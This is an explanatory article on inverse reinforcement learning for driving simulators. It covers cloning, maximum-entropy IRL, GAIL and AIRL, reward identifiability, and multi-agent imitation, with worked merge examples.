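# Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large-Scale Driving Simulators

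## How objectives are inferred from driving

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means working out, from recorded behaviour, an objective that would make that behaviour the best choice or close to it. The objective is a reward function, a rule that scores each situation and each action. In an early use of IRL, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used over 100,000 miles of GPS traces to infer what Pittsburgh taxi drivers look for in a route. Researchers now attempt the harder task of inferring objectives for many road users at once, across thousands of recorded traffic scenes, using a fast simulator for the trial and error.

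In one such scene, a car comes down a slip road towards a motorway lane where two cars are driving about thirty metres apart. It speeds up and moves into the gap, and the car behind eases off. A recording gives the positions of all three cars ten times a second. It shows where the merging car went, but the driver's aims are less clear. The driver may have wanted to save time, to avoid stopping at the end of the slip road, or some mixture of the two. IRL is an attempt to estimate how much weight the driver gave to each aim.

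The *state* of this scene at one instant is everything that affects what happens next, namely the map and the position, speed and heading of every car. The merging driver sees only part of the state, called the *observation*. An *action* is what the driver does with the pedals and the wheel over the next tenth of a second. A *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is usually a neural network, and it usually gives a probability for each possible action. Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches by trial and error for a policy that collects a high total reward over time, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. IRL instead starts from behaviour and infers the reward.

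A merge involves more than one driver, and the usual mathematical model of such a situation is a *Markov game* with n agents. At each step, agent i receives its own observation of the state s and uses its own policy to choose an action aᵢ. The next state s′ comes from a probability distribution T(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ) that depends on the current state and every agent's action, and agent i receives its own reward rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ). "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. With a single agent, the game is a Markov decision process, the setting in which researchers first developed IRL.

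Traffic poses a problem because the best action under a given reward depends on the policies of everybody else, which a driver has no access to. For example, pushing into a small gap has no downside for the merging driver if the car behind always makes room, but it ends in a crash if that car never does. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli et al., 2026) makes the same point about automated cars, which must act on partial observations and guesses about what others intend.

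### Copying the driver, and why the copy drifts

The simplest way to learn from recorded driving, without inferring an objective, is *behavioural cloning*. It trains a network to predict the recorded action from each observation, and the training loss is the average mismatch between the predicted and recorded actions. The method needs no reward or simulator, and it works well as long as the car stays in situations like the recorded ones.

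A cloned policy drifts away from the situations in its training data. Suppose it steers slightly too far left during a merge. A second later, the car is closer to the lane marking than any driver in the data ever was. The network has no examples from that position, so its next error is likely to be bigger. *Flow-ERD* (2026), a paper on traffic simulation, explains that the network predicts the next state from a logged history in training, but from a history of its own earlier outputs in the simulator. This change in inputs is called covariate shift, and the growing error it causes is called compounding error.

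*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates a classic bound on how bad this can get. Suppose the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step of an H-step run and never recovers from its first error. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and spoils the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Summed over t, the loss grows roughly as εH². With one error in a thousand steps, a run of 50 steps (five seconds at ten steps a second) loses about 1.3 steps on average, and doubling the run to 100 steps nearly quadruples the loss to about 4.9. The paper also proves that without further assumptions no imitation algorithm can beat the H² growth in the worst case, even if it can interact with the environment.

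The theoretical results are worse for continuous actions such as steering and acceleration. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run even when the physical system is stable, because the instability arises in the feedback loop between the system and an imperfect copy of the expert. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that errors appear to compound less when actions are discrete, and that changing the loss function may then remove the dependence on the length of the run. Cloning may therefore work better in a simulator that limits each car to a few steering and acceleration values than in one with continuous controls. These are all worst-case results, however, and *The Pitfalls* reports preliminary evidence that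 more complex policies may escape the exponential growth and that expert data with good coverage avoids it.

The best-known remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), whose test problems included steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart. DAgger lets the learner drive, asks the expert for the right action in each state the learner reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again. Another remedy is to collect demonstrations that start from a disturbed state and return to normal driving. *LaWanle* (2026) still treats both as the standard remedies for cloned driving policies and uses both. An approach that takes less effort is to have the network choose k actions at a time before observing the state again, or act on a state from several steps earlier. According to *Why Does Action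 Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), either change reduces the worst case from 2^H to about (k + 1)^(H/k), which is still exponential.

Methods that repeatedly question the expert don't suit recorded traffic very well, because nobody can ask a recorded driver what they would have done half a metre further left. Rahmani and colleagues call this questioning expensive and hard to scale. They also describe a failure that matters more for simulation, in which cloned road users can match the distribution of logged driving but still respond implausibly when another car does something that isn't in the log.

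### What an objective adds to behaviour

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why anyone who only wants to imitate behavior, such as human driving, should infer the objective behind it. Learning a cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) can take a great deal of computation, and it still doesn't produce a policy for choosing actions.

The main reason to infer a reward rather than only learn a policy is that the reward can be reused. A policy is a set of responses to the situations it was trained on, whereas a reward can be used to train a new policy for a junction or vehicle that the old one was not trained on. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call policies less portable than rewards for this reason. Whether driving rewards transfer well in practice is an open question, and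 Rahmani and colleagues warn that they may not transfer to other road layouts or traffic densities.

Another reason to infer objectives is to explain driving behavior. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, report the common complaint that learned planners are black boxes, which makes them hard to verify and debug. An engineer can at least read and dispute a reward that specifies how much speed a driver gives up to avoid a given amount of braking.

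Writing rewards by hand is also laborious. Fu and colleagues give "socially acceptable" behaviour as an example of something difficult to specify, and a naive formula can produce behaviour that nobody intended. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) write in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* that a badly specified reward makes cars too timid or too aggressive, and that other drivers can't make sense of either behaviour.

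### Maximum-entropy IRL: fitting weights to hand-chosen features

The older methods start with a list of things that drivers plausibly care about. Each becomes a *feature*, a number computed from a trajectory. Wu and colleagues used the squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, forward and sideways acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and two measures of closeness to the other car. The reward of a trajectory ξ is a weighted sum of its features, R(ξ) = w · f(ξ), and the problem is to find the weights w.

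Human drivers aren't perfect optimisers, and many reward functions would explain the same driving equally well. Ziebart and colleagues dealt with the imperfection by modelling a probability distribution over whole trajectories. Among all distributions whose average features match those of the demonstrations, they took the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond that match. It has the form

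P(ξ) = exp(w · f(ξ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w · f(ξ′)) over all possible trajectories ξ′.

Two trajectories with equal reward are equally probable, and each additional unit of reward makes a trajectory e ≈ 2.7 times as probable. Wu and colleagues also multiply the reward by a constant β, which represents how close drivers come to optimising perfectly, and set β to 1.

The weights should make the recorded driving as probable as possible. For one demonstration ξ* the log-likelihood is

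L(w) = w · f(ξ*) − log Z(w).

The derivative of log Z is the average of the features under the model's own distribution, so

∇L(w) = f(ξ*) − Σ P(ξ′) f(ξ′).

The gradient is the observed features minus the features the model predicts. If the driver braked less than the model predicts, the weight on braking goes down. With many demonstrations, the gradient is the average of these differences, and learning stops when the observed and predicted features agree. When actions have deterministic outcomes, gradient ascent can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one.

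The sum over all trajectories is the hardest part to compute, because the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the trip. Ziebart and colleagues used a road network of over 300,000 segments. Because the network was discrete, they could compute the expected features with a backward and a forward sweep through it, without listing any paths. The route their model predicted overlapped with 78.8% of the distance that the taxis drove, compared with 72.4% for a model that always picks the fastest route. The exact sweep is not feasible for a merge, because a merge involves other vehicles, which the route problem leaves out, and its positions and speeds vary continuously.

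The usual workaround is to generate a modest set of candidate trajectories for each scene and sum over only those. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined ten target speeds with up to three lane choices, giving roughly 10 to 30 candidates per scene. It used the candidate that ended nearest to the recorded end point in place of the demonstration.

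In an example of a single update, a driver behind a gap sees a merging car coming and can keep lane, brake, or change lane. The two features, progress and harsh braking, are (1, 0) for keeping lane, (0.4, 1) for braking, and (1.3, 0.5) for changing lane. All weights start at zero, so each option starts with a probability of one third. The expected progress is (1 + 0.4 + 1.3)/3 = 0.9, and the expected harsh braking is (0 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5. The driver kept lane, so the observed features are (1, 0). The gradient is the observed features minus the expected ones, (1, 0) − (0.9, 0.5) = (0.1, −0.5). With a step size of 1, the new weights are also (0.1, −0.5).

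| Candidate | Progress | Harsh braking | Probability before | Reward after the update | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane (recorded) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Brake | 0.4 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.46 | 0.24 |
| Change lane | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.12 | 0.34 |

After one step, the weights inferred for this driver mildly reward progress and clearly penalise harsh braking, and the recorded choice has become the most probable. With only this one demonstration, further steps would make the weights grow in magnitude without limit, because no finite weights give the recorded choice a probability of exactly one. Wu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both prevent this by penalising large weights.

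The example also shows that the inferred preference depends on which candidates are listed. Removing "brake" and repeating the calculation with the two remaining candidates changes the expected features to (1.15, 0.25) and the gradient to (−0.15, −0.25), so the same driver, doing the same thing, now appears to dislike progress. Wu and colleagues addressed a version of this problem. Their sampler covered some regions of the feature space more densely than others, which biases the probabilities, so they resampled to even out the coverage. They also restricted the sampler to collision-free paths, which makes the estimate more efficient but means that the learned weights need not reflect the driver's wish to avoid a crash. Huang and colleagues instead made predicted collisions a feature with its own weight.

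Both groups worked on a small version of the Markov game. Wu and colleagues fitted a model of human drivers entering a roundabout to 150 recorded pairs of one merging and one circulating car, and tested it on 83 more. Huang and colleagues planned only for the vehicle whose sensors had recorded the scene, which they treated as an example of human driving. Scoring every road user jointly would be much harder because the number of joint outcomes grows exponentially with the number of road users. With 20 candidates each, two cars have 400 joint outcomes and ten cars have about ten trillion.

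### What the simulator does

Methods that avoid candidate lists need a simulator in which a policy can drive. A data-driven simulator starts from a *scenario*, a recording of one traffic scene that lasts a few seconds and includes the map and road users. It places all the road users at their recorded starting positions and then advances in short time steps, for example a tenth of a second each. At each step, it computes an observation for every *controlled agent* (a simulated road user driven by the policy under study), such as the agent's speed, the nearby road edges and the positions of its neighbours. The policy returns an action for each agent, and a simple vehicle model turns the steering and acceleration into a new position. The simulator then checks for collisions and for cars that have left the road. When the scenario ends, the simulator resets it. The simulator can run many scenarios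 at once because it doesn't render camera images.

The easy way to move the road users that the policy doesn't drive is *log replay*, in which each follows its recorded path regardless of what happens around it. Replay is realistic as long as the controlled car does what the original driver did. Suppose that in the merge, the controlled car enters the gap a second later than in the recording. The replayed car behind still slows down when it did in the log, before the controlled car has moved over, then speeds up and hits it. The simulator records a collision that a real driver would have prevented. A method that learns from such runs may infer that late merging is dangerous, or that human drivers are afraid of small gaps.

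In earlier work, Huang and colleagues used log replay and a simple car-following rule. They later replaced both with a network that predicts how other road users will respond to each candidate plan, arguing that a planner that ignores these reactions becomes too cautious or too aggressive. Predictions that took the plan into account were about 10% more accurate than predictions that ignored it.

If every road user is a controlled agent, a car can brake for one that pulls in ahead of it, and the simulation is the full Markov game. However, each car's surroundings then change whenever the policy changes. Rahmani and colleagues point out that separate learners in one scene make the environment non-stationary for each other, and that a central learner for all of them can require too much computation. One compromise, which they trace to a method called PS-GAIL, is to let all cars share one policy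 network.

### Adversarial methods: a classifier in place of the features

Classical IRL has an *inner loop* that runs reinforcement learning to find the best policy each time the reward estimate changes. Each run takes seconds for a toy problem, but a neural network that drives in traffic needs a full training run each time, and the method requires many of them. Ho and Ermon's *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL) avoids this repetition by improving the policy and its training signal together in small steps.

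The signal comes from a *discriminator*, a classifier that receives a state and an action and outputs D(s, a), the probability that the pair comes from a demonstration and not from the current policy. The two networks play a minimax game:

min over π, max over D: E_demo[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

The first average runs over recorded driving and the second over driving by the policy π. The discriminator's training pushes the expression up, which amounts to classifying correctly. The policy's training pushes it down, by making the simulated driving harder to tell from the recorded kind. H(π) is the entropy of the policy, and the constant λ sets how strongly the objective favours varied actions. In practice the training loop is short:

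1. Run the current policy in the simulator and store what each controlled agent saw and did.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates these samples better from the demonstrations.
3. Turn the discriminator's output on each simulated step into a reward.
4. Improve the policy a little with that reward, and start again.

For the last step, most researchers use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which collects driving data with the current policy, then makes actions that led to more reward than expected more probable and the others less probable. PPO limits how much one update can change these probabilities, because data collected under the old policy is unreliable for evaluating a very different one. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, an earlier, related method with the same purpose.

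Ho and Ermon proved that, with the best possible discriminator, this game minimises a distance between two distributions: how often the demonstrator visits each combination of state and action, and how often the policy does. This also makes compounding error less of a problem than in cloning, because the policy trains on the states it reaches itself. If it drifts towards the lane marking, the discriminator classifies the drift as unlike the data. In their experiments, on simulated robots and classic control problems with demonstrations from trained policies, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. Cloning never exceeded 60% on the hardest task, a walking humanoid, though it needed less data than GAIL on an easy reaching task. GAIL required about as much simulation as training the demonstrators from scratch had taken. Rahmani and colleagues credit Kuefler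 and co-workers with first applying GAIL to driving. On recorded highway traffic, it kept lanes and followed cars more realistically than cloning, especially in long runs.

GAIL's reward for one simulated step is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the step came from a demonstration. *Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning* (AIRL), introduced by Fu and colleagues, uses the same adversarial training but with the reward log D − log(1 − D).

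| D, the probability that the step is a demonstration | GAIL reward | AIRL reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

Papers differ in how they define D, so their formulas may not match the ones here. Ho and Ermon, and Rahmani and colleagues following them, define it as the probability that a sample comes from the policy, which swaps D and 1 − D throughout. Fu and colleagues use the table's convention, but the reward has its sign reversed in their background section, though not in their algorithm.

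GAIL's and AIRL's rewards differ in more than scale. GAIL's reward is never negative, so a car gets some reward for every step it stays in the scene, however oddly it drives. AIRL's reward is negative for steps that look more like the policy's driving than the demonstrators'. The more important difference is that GAIL's reward can train a policy but leaves no usable objective once training succeeds. When the policy drives just like the demonstrators, the best discriminator can only guess, so D is 0.5 everywhere and GAIL's reward is the same for a smooth merge as for a swerve into the barrier. For this reason, Fu and colleagues don't count GAIL as an IRL method.

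AIRL gets round this by giving the discriminator a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s)).

Here f is a learned network, and π(a | s) is the probability that the current policy gives to the action, which the program already has. The AIRL reward simplifies to f(s, a) − log π(a | s). The policy is therefore rewarded with f plus a bonus for actions it seldom takes, which is the same preference for high entropy as in the work of Ziebart and colleagues. When D settles at 0.5, exp f must equal π, so f still contains the information.

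What f holds at that point is the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than what the policy would do on average from the same state. That is a legitimate reward, but it is bound up with the particular roads and vehicles of the training, and in several of Fu and colleagues' tests a policy trained on it merely mimicked the old behaviour after the environment had changed. So they split f into parts, using the next state s′ as well:

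f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

In AIRL, the h terms are meant to absorb the effects of the training environment, leaving g to be re-used elsewhere, provided that the environment and the inputs to g meet certain conditions. In tests that again used demonstrations from trained policies, AIRL imitated about as well as GAIL and did far better when the environment changed between learning and re-use.

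Those were single agents with no other learners around them. When adversarial training is applied to the merge, with the policy controlling all three cars, the discriminator's output becomes hard to interpret. If the car behind brakes too late, the merging car has to swerve, which looks unlike the recorded driving even though the other car made the mistake. Rahmani and colleagues describe the discriminator's feedback in such settings as noisy and unreliable because each car's behavior depends heavily on the cars around it.

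## Theory: what driving data can and cannot determine

Different reward functions can produce exactly the same driving, so recordings of that driving cannot show which one describes what the driver wants. Better training can make a discriminator's feedback less noisy, and more recordings can make the statistics more precise, but neither removes this ambiguity.

### Rewards that fit equally well

The simplest reward consistent with any driving data is one that is the same for every action in every state. Every policy then collects the same total, so merging as the recorded driver did is optimal, but so is swerving into a barrier. Multiplying a reward by ten also leaves the best policy unchanged.

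Maximum-entropy IRL rules out a constant reward, which would make every action equally probable, but it doesn't determine the reward's scale. Doubling all the rewards makes the modelled driver more consistent, and so does doubling β, the constant for how close drivers come to optimising perfectly. Only the product of β and the reward affects behaviour, so Wu and colleagues could set β to 1. If one driver's fitted weights are all twice another's, the first driver may care more about everything or may just be less erratic.

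Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which driving behavior is best, as long as all runs are equally long. But if a crash removes a car from the simulation, adding a positive constant at each step encourages the car to survive longer, and adding a negative one encourages it to crash early.

*Potential-based shaping* is harder to spot. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and change the reward to

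r̂(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms, discounted and summed over a run that starts in s₀, are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Everything cancels except a number that depends only on where the run began, so all policies gain or lose the same amount and the best one stays the best. If the potential is higher further down the slip road, for instance, the new reward appears to show a driver who enjoys the slip road itself, when the original driver only wanted to reach the motorway. Both drive identically. (The cancellation needs a run that goes on forever or a potential of zero where it ends. In a nine-second scenario of 90 steps with γ = 0.99, the potential of the last state still counts with a weight of 0.40.)

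Under maximum-entropy IRL, shaping is the only ambiguity left in the reward once the scale is fixed. Two rewards lead to the same policy exactly when they differ by a shaping term, averaged over the possible next states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) traces this result to 2002 work by the economists Magnac and Thesmar. The theorem assumes the dynamics and discount factor are known, and it holds for any amount of data.

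The ambiguity matters when someone reuses the reward. Fu and colleagues show that a shaped reward can stop working when the dynamics change, because the shaping term depends on the old dynamics. Suppose a learned reward gives credit for pressing the brake pedal near a queue, and part of that credit is the value of being slower a moment later. This credit is appropriate on a dry road, where pressing the pedal slows the car, but on ice the car hardly slows and the reward still gives the same credit. A policy trained on this reward may then brake where it should have left more room earlier.

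Economists usually remove the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state. Kang's example is a classic study of when to replace bus engines, in which the cost of a new engine is part of the model. Once this *anchor action* is fixed, the observed choices, the dynamics and the discount factor determine the rest of the reward. No driving action has an obvious reward to fix. An analyst could assume that holding speed and heading has zero reward, but this would have to be true even one metre behind a parked lorry. If the assumption is wrong, the recovered reward is a shaped version of the true one, which still reproduces the logged driving but may fail on a different road.

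### When AIRL recovers a reward that transfers

AIRL is designed to learn the potential rather than have it specified in advance. Its function f contains a term g, meant to recover the reward, and a term h, meant to recover the potential. Fu and colleagues proved that g matches the true reward up to a constant if both depend only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and the states are sufficiently connected. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and the *decomposability condition* requires that chains of these links connect all states.

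The argument is short. After perfect training, f equals the advantage of each action for the demonstrator. Write V(s) for the total reward the demonstrator expects from state s onwards. Then

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), and therefore

γ[h(s′) − V(s′)] = r(s) − g(s) + h(s) − V(s).

The right-hand side doesn't involve s′, so h − V must have the same value in every state that can follow s. Because the links connect all the states, h − V is constant everywhere, so g can differ from r only by a constant.

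In a toy problem with 16 states, Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward when the reward term g depended only on the state. When g also depended on actions, it became a shaped advantage. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs and trained a new policy on the recovered state-only reward. The new policy scored 130, about 40% of the 316 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. A GAIL policy copied from the intact robot scored −59.

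Kang argues that a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, connected states and perfectly completed training are all essential conditions. He also points out that an ordinary statistical fit to the recorded choices would give the same f as perfect adversarial training, so the extra information about the reward comes from the assumptions.

Driving meets these conditions poorly, because comfort depends on acceleration and jerk, which describe actions. The designer can partly fix this by including a car's latest acceleration in its state, so that the reward penalizes harsh braking one step later. But the designer has to know in advance which actions matter, and a state-only reward can make imitation worse. On a simulated running robot, Fu and colleagues' state-only version scored 892, while the version with actions scored 1,840.

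Other road users are a more serious obstacle because they make transitions random. A simulator's vehicle model may be deterministic, but a merging driver's next state also depends on what the car behind does, which nobody can predict with certainty. In Kang's analysis, the proof fails in two places when transitions are random. AIRL's shaping term uses the single observed next state, while the advantage involves an average over all possible next states. Later researchers replaced the single outcome with a model's estimate of that average. Even then, the data identify the reward only if the available actions lead to next states varied enough to expose every non-constant potential.

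Since other drivers are part of each car's dynamics, changing the drivers changes the dynamics. A reward learned among patient commuters may contain a potential that reflects their patience. Using that reward in a city with more aggressive drivers poses the same problem as using the brake-pedal reward on ice, even if the roads are identical.

Recorded scenarios also may not meet the condition on links, because no action takes a car from a junction in one recording to a motorway in another. If the state includes the map, the theorem allows a separate unknown constant for each disconnected set of states, so it cannot establish whether one scene is more rewarding than another. A network given only the nearby road and cars will treat similar places alike, which may avoid this problem in practice, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

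### Preferences and beliefs

The theorems so far assume that the driver and the analyst agree about the dynamics. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that IRL and the economists' version of it both assume people choose actions to maximise their expected reward, given their beliefs about what those actions will lead to. A traffic log doesn't record the rewards or the beliefs.

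Suppose drivers at a merge yield 88% of the time and push in otherwise. In a *logit* model, which is maximum-entropy IRL with two options, the probability of yielding is 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)), where Δ is how much more reward the driver expects from yielding than from pushing in. So Δ = log(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

If the two options differ only in danger, a driver who assigns a loss of 20 to a collision and believes that pushing in has a 10% risk of causing one has an expected loss of 20 × 0.10 = 2. A driver who assigns a loss of 100 and believes the risk is 2% has the same expected loss. A third driver sees no danger but values being courteous at 2. All three fit the log equally well, but they would behave differently from one another if their beliefs changed.

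| Driver | Yields at the usual merge | Yields when convinced that the risk is 5% | Yields when certain that the other car will make room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision cost 20, believed risk 10% | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Collision cost 100, believed risk 2% | 88% | 99% | 50% |
| Courtesy worth 2, no believed risk | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Researchers who infer a reward inside a simulator normally assume that drivers' beliefs match the simulator. If pushing in causes a crash in 2% of simulated attempts and the model includes no courtesy, the inferred collision cost is 100 for all three drivers. A new policy trained on that cost in the same simulator yields 88% of the time, as the logged drivers do, so retraining doesn't reveal the mistake. The mistake shows up at a different merge where the risk really is 10%. The first driver, who is right about the danger there, still yields 88% of the time, but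 the inferred cost gives an expected loss of 10, which predicts that the driver almost never pushes in.

The 88% figure pools many drivers, because a log seldom records one driver at the same merge many times. It would arise if each driver yielded at random 88% of the time, but also if 88% of drivers always yielded and 12% never did.

Rawat and Rust explain that economists treat apparent randomness as a sign that the decision maker has information the analyst lacks, such as a flash of headlights at a merge. Maximum-entropy IRL instead models a driver who prefers to vary their actions. Kang proves that, under a standard assumption about how the hidden information is distributed, the two accounts predict the same behaviour, so recorded states and actions cannot distinguish them.

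### Several drivers and several equilibria

A reward function predicts a definite best policy when there is one driver, but when there are several, each driver's best policy depends on what the others do. The prediction then has to be an *equilibrium*, a set of policies that jointly satisfy a specified condition. The best-known kind is the *Nash equilibrium*, in which each policy is a best response to all the others.

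The same rewards can allow several equilibria. Suppose the merging car and a car on the motorway each decide whether to go or wait. If one goes and the other waits, the car that goes gets 2 and the car that waits gets 1. If both wait, they get 0, and if both go, they crash and get −10 each. This game has three Nash equilibria. In one, the merging car goes first, and in another, the motorway car does. In the third, each driver goes with a probability of 2/13, and about one encounter in 42 ends in a crash. Even an analyst who knew the drivers' rewards exactly couldn't predict who goes first without an assumption about which equilibrium people play.

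If merging drivers in a town always wait, it is difficult to tell whether they dislike risk more than motorway drivers do or are simply following a local convention.

Song and co-workers introduced multi-agent GAIL in 2018. It extends GAIL to Markov games by scoring each agent's behaviour against demonstrations of that agent. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) write in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the method is based on the Nash equilibrium. In the town, it would copy the convention without explaining it and, like single-agent GAIL, would not yield a usable reward.

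Yu and colleagues wanted to recover the rewards as well, but the Nash equilibrium suited this poorly because it assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Economists already had an alternative, *logistic quantal response equilibrium*, which *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes among other solution concepts for imperfect players. It allows mistakes but makes them less likely the more reward they lose. However, it is still a set of conditions that the policies must jointly satisfy, and it doesn't directly give the probability of the recorded behaviour.

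Yu and colleagues therefore defined the *logistic stochastic best response equilibrium*. It models drivers as taking turns revising their planned actions before anyone moves. Each driver picks an action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected return), treating the others' current plans as fixed. After enough rounds, the probabilities of the joint plans converge, and these are the prediction. For a game with several time steps, the construction starts at the last step and works backwards.

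In the merge game with β = 1, this procedure predicts that the merging car goes first in 47% of encounters, the motorway car goes first in another 47%, both wait in 6%, and both go in fewer than one in 100,000. The prediction is unique, which is convenient for fitting rewards, but the procedure cannot produce a one-sided convention between drivers with equal rewards. An analyst who applies this model to the town where merging drivers always wait has to conclude that their rewards differ from those of the motorway drivers, so the inferred rewards depend partly on the assumed equilibrium.

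Yu and colleagues built the multi-agent AIRL algorithm on this idea. The probability of a joint action is too hard to compute directly, so they replaced it with the product of each agent's action probability given the other agents' actions. This approximation approaches the right answer as the data grow, provided that the demonstrators play the assumed equilibrium and that it is unique. Each agent has its own AIRL discriminator, with its own g and h. The shaping problem therefore arises for every agent, because shaping any agent's rewards leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, according to a proof that Yu and colleagues cite.

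They tested the method on three simple simulated tasks with two or three agents, using 200 episodes of demonstrations from policies trained on known rewards. In a competitive task, where one agent tries to keep another away from a target, the recovered rewards had an average linear correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, against 0.45 for the discriminator outputs of multi-agent GAIL. On the cooperative navigation task, the GAIL correlation started high and fell during training, as the theory predicts. A correlation of 0.69 leaves about half the variance in the true reward unexplained. The conditions were also favourable, with far fewer agents than a busy junction and demonstrators trained to maximise a known reward.

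### Why matching the log does not fix the responses

Even if the aim is only to reproduce traffic, not to recover the true rewards, a perfect match to the log leaves something undetermined when there are several agents. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*. They consider a coordinator that recommends an action to every agent, such as a navigation app that sends drivers along different routes. In a traffic simulation, the shared policy network can act as the coordinator because it chooses the actions of all controlled agents.

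Let σ_E be the demonstrated coordinator and σ the learned one, and let Jᵢ(σ) be the total reward that agent i expects when everybody follows σ. The *value gap* is

max over i of [Jᵢ(σ_E) − Jᵢ(σ)],

the most that any agent loses when the learned coordinator replaces the demonstrated one and everybody obeys. Now let a single agent i depart from the recommendations according to some rule φ, while the others keep following them. The *regret* of σ is the most that any agent could gain in this way,

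R(σ) = max over i and φ of [Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ)],

and the *regret gap* is R(σ) − R(σ_E). If it is large, the imitation gives somebody a reason to misbehave that the original traffic did not.

Tang and colleagues split agent i's gain from deviating into three parts:

Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ) = [Jᵢ(σ, φ) − Jᵢ(σ_E, φ)] + [Jᵢ(σ_E, φ) − Jᵢ(σ_E)] + [Jᵢ(σ_E) − Jᵢ(σ)].

The last bracket is the ordinary difference in value, which imitation can shrink. The middle bracket depends only on the demonstrators, so no learner can change it. The first bracket compares how the learned and the demonstrated traffic respond to an agent that is already deviating. Demonstrations in which nobody deviates contain no information about that response.

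A motorist might drive along the hard shoulder past a queue and force a way in at the front. Real drivers might close the gap, or brake late and sound the horn, so the motorist would gain little. If no log contains this manoeuvre, a learned policy for the simulated drivers can match every recorded situation perfectly and still stop the whole queue when the motorist cuts in. Driving on the shoulder then earns a high reward in the simulation. Because reinforcement learning favours behaviour that earns high reward, a company that trains its automated car in this traffic may end up with a car that drives on the shoulder.

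Tang and colleagues prove a worst-case result by constructing a game in which the learned policy visits every combination of state and joint action exactly as often as the demonstrators do. The value gap is therefore zero under any reward, but the regret gap grows in proportion to the length of the run, H. Infinitely many demonstrations would not help, because the deviation that causes the regret leads to a state the demonstrators never enter. Not every imitation of traffic necessarily has this weakness. A neural network may happen to respond sensibly in unfamiliar states, but the data don't guarantee it.

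Positive guarantees need stronger assumptions. One is *coverage*, which means that the demonstrators visit every state with at least some frequency c. Another is *recoverability*, which means that a single deviation reduces value by at most u. If the imitation error is ε per step, the value gap grows at worst like εH² for joint behavioural cloning and like εH for joint IRL, so practice in a simulator helps in the same way as with one agent. The worst-case regret gap is εuH/c for both methods. If the rarest state turns up once in a million steps, the factor 1/c is a million, and letting the policy practise in the simulator does not reduce it.

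Tang and colleagues propose two algorithms that reduce the bound to εuH. MALICE gives more weight to demonstrations from states that would become common after a deviation, but it still needs coverage. BLADES extends DAgger by also querying the demonstrator after deviations, so, like DAgger, it is unsuited to recorded traffic. Both algorithms are theoretical, and the paper gives no practical implementation of either. Recoverability is also a strong assumption for driving. Tang and colleagues use a "car crash" as an example of a mistake that even the expert could not recover from, and in that case u can be as large as the length of the whole run.

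### Choosing a reward and collecting data that narrows the choice

If many rewards fit the data, someone still has to decide which policy to deploy. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call these rewards the *feasible set* and classify existing methods by how they choose from it. Many methods use whichever feasible reward the algorithm finds, which works well if that reward is close to the true one but can fail badly otherwise. A more cautious approach is to choose the policy whose worst result over the feasible set is least bad, but this can be too conservative and is hard to compute.

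Lazzati and Metelli prefer to average the rewards that remain consistent with the data. They show that the obvious method, which treats all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, favours some policies before any data arrive, because more rewards make those policies optimal. They correct for this bias and derive a formula for the average, which an ordinary planner can then use as its reward. Their analysis covers a single agent with finitely many states and actions. The average is still a guess, and for the three drivers at the merge it would fall somewhere between fear and courtesy and might not describe any of them.

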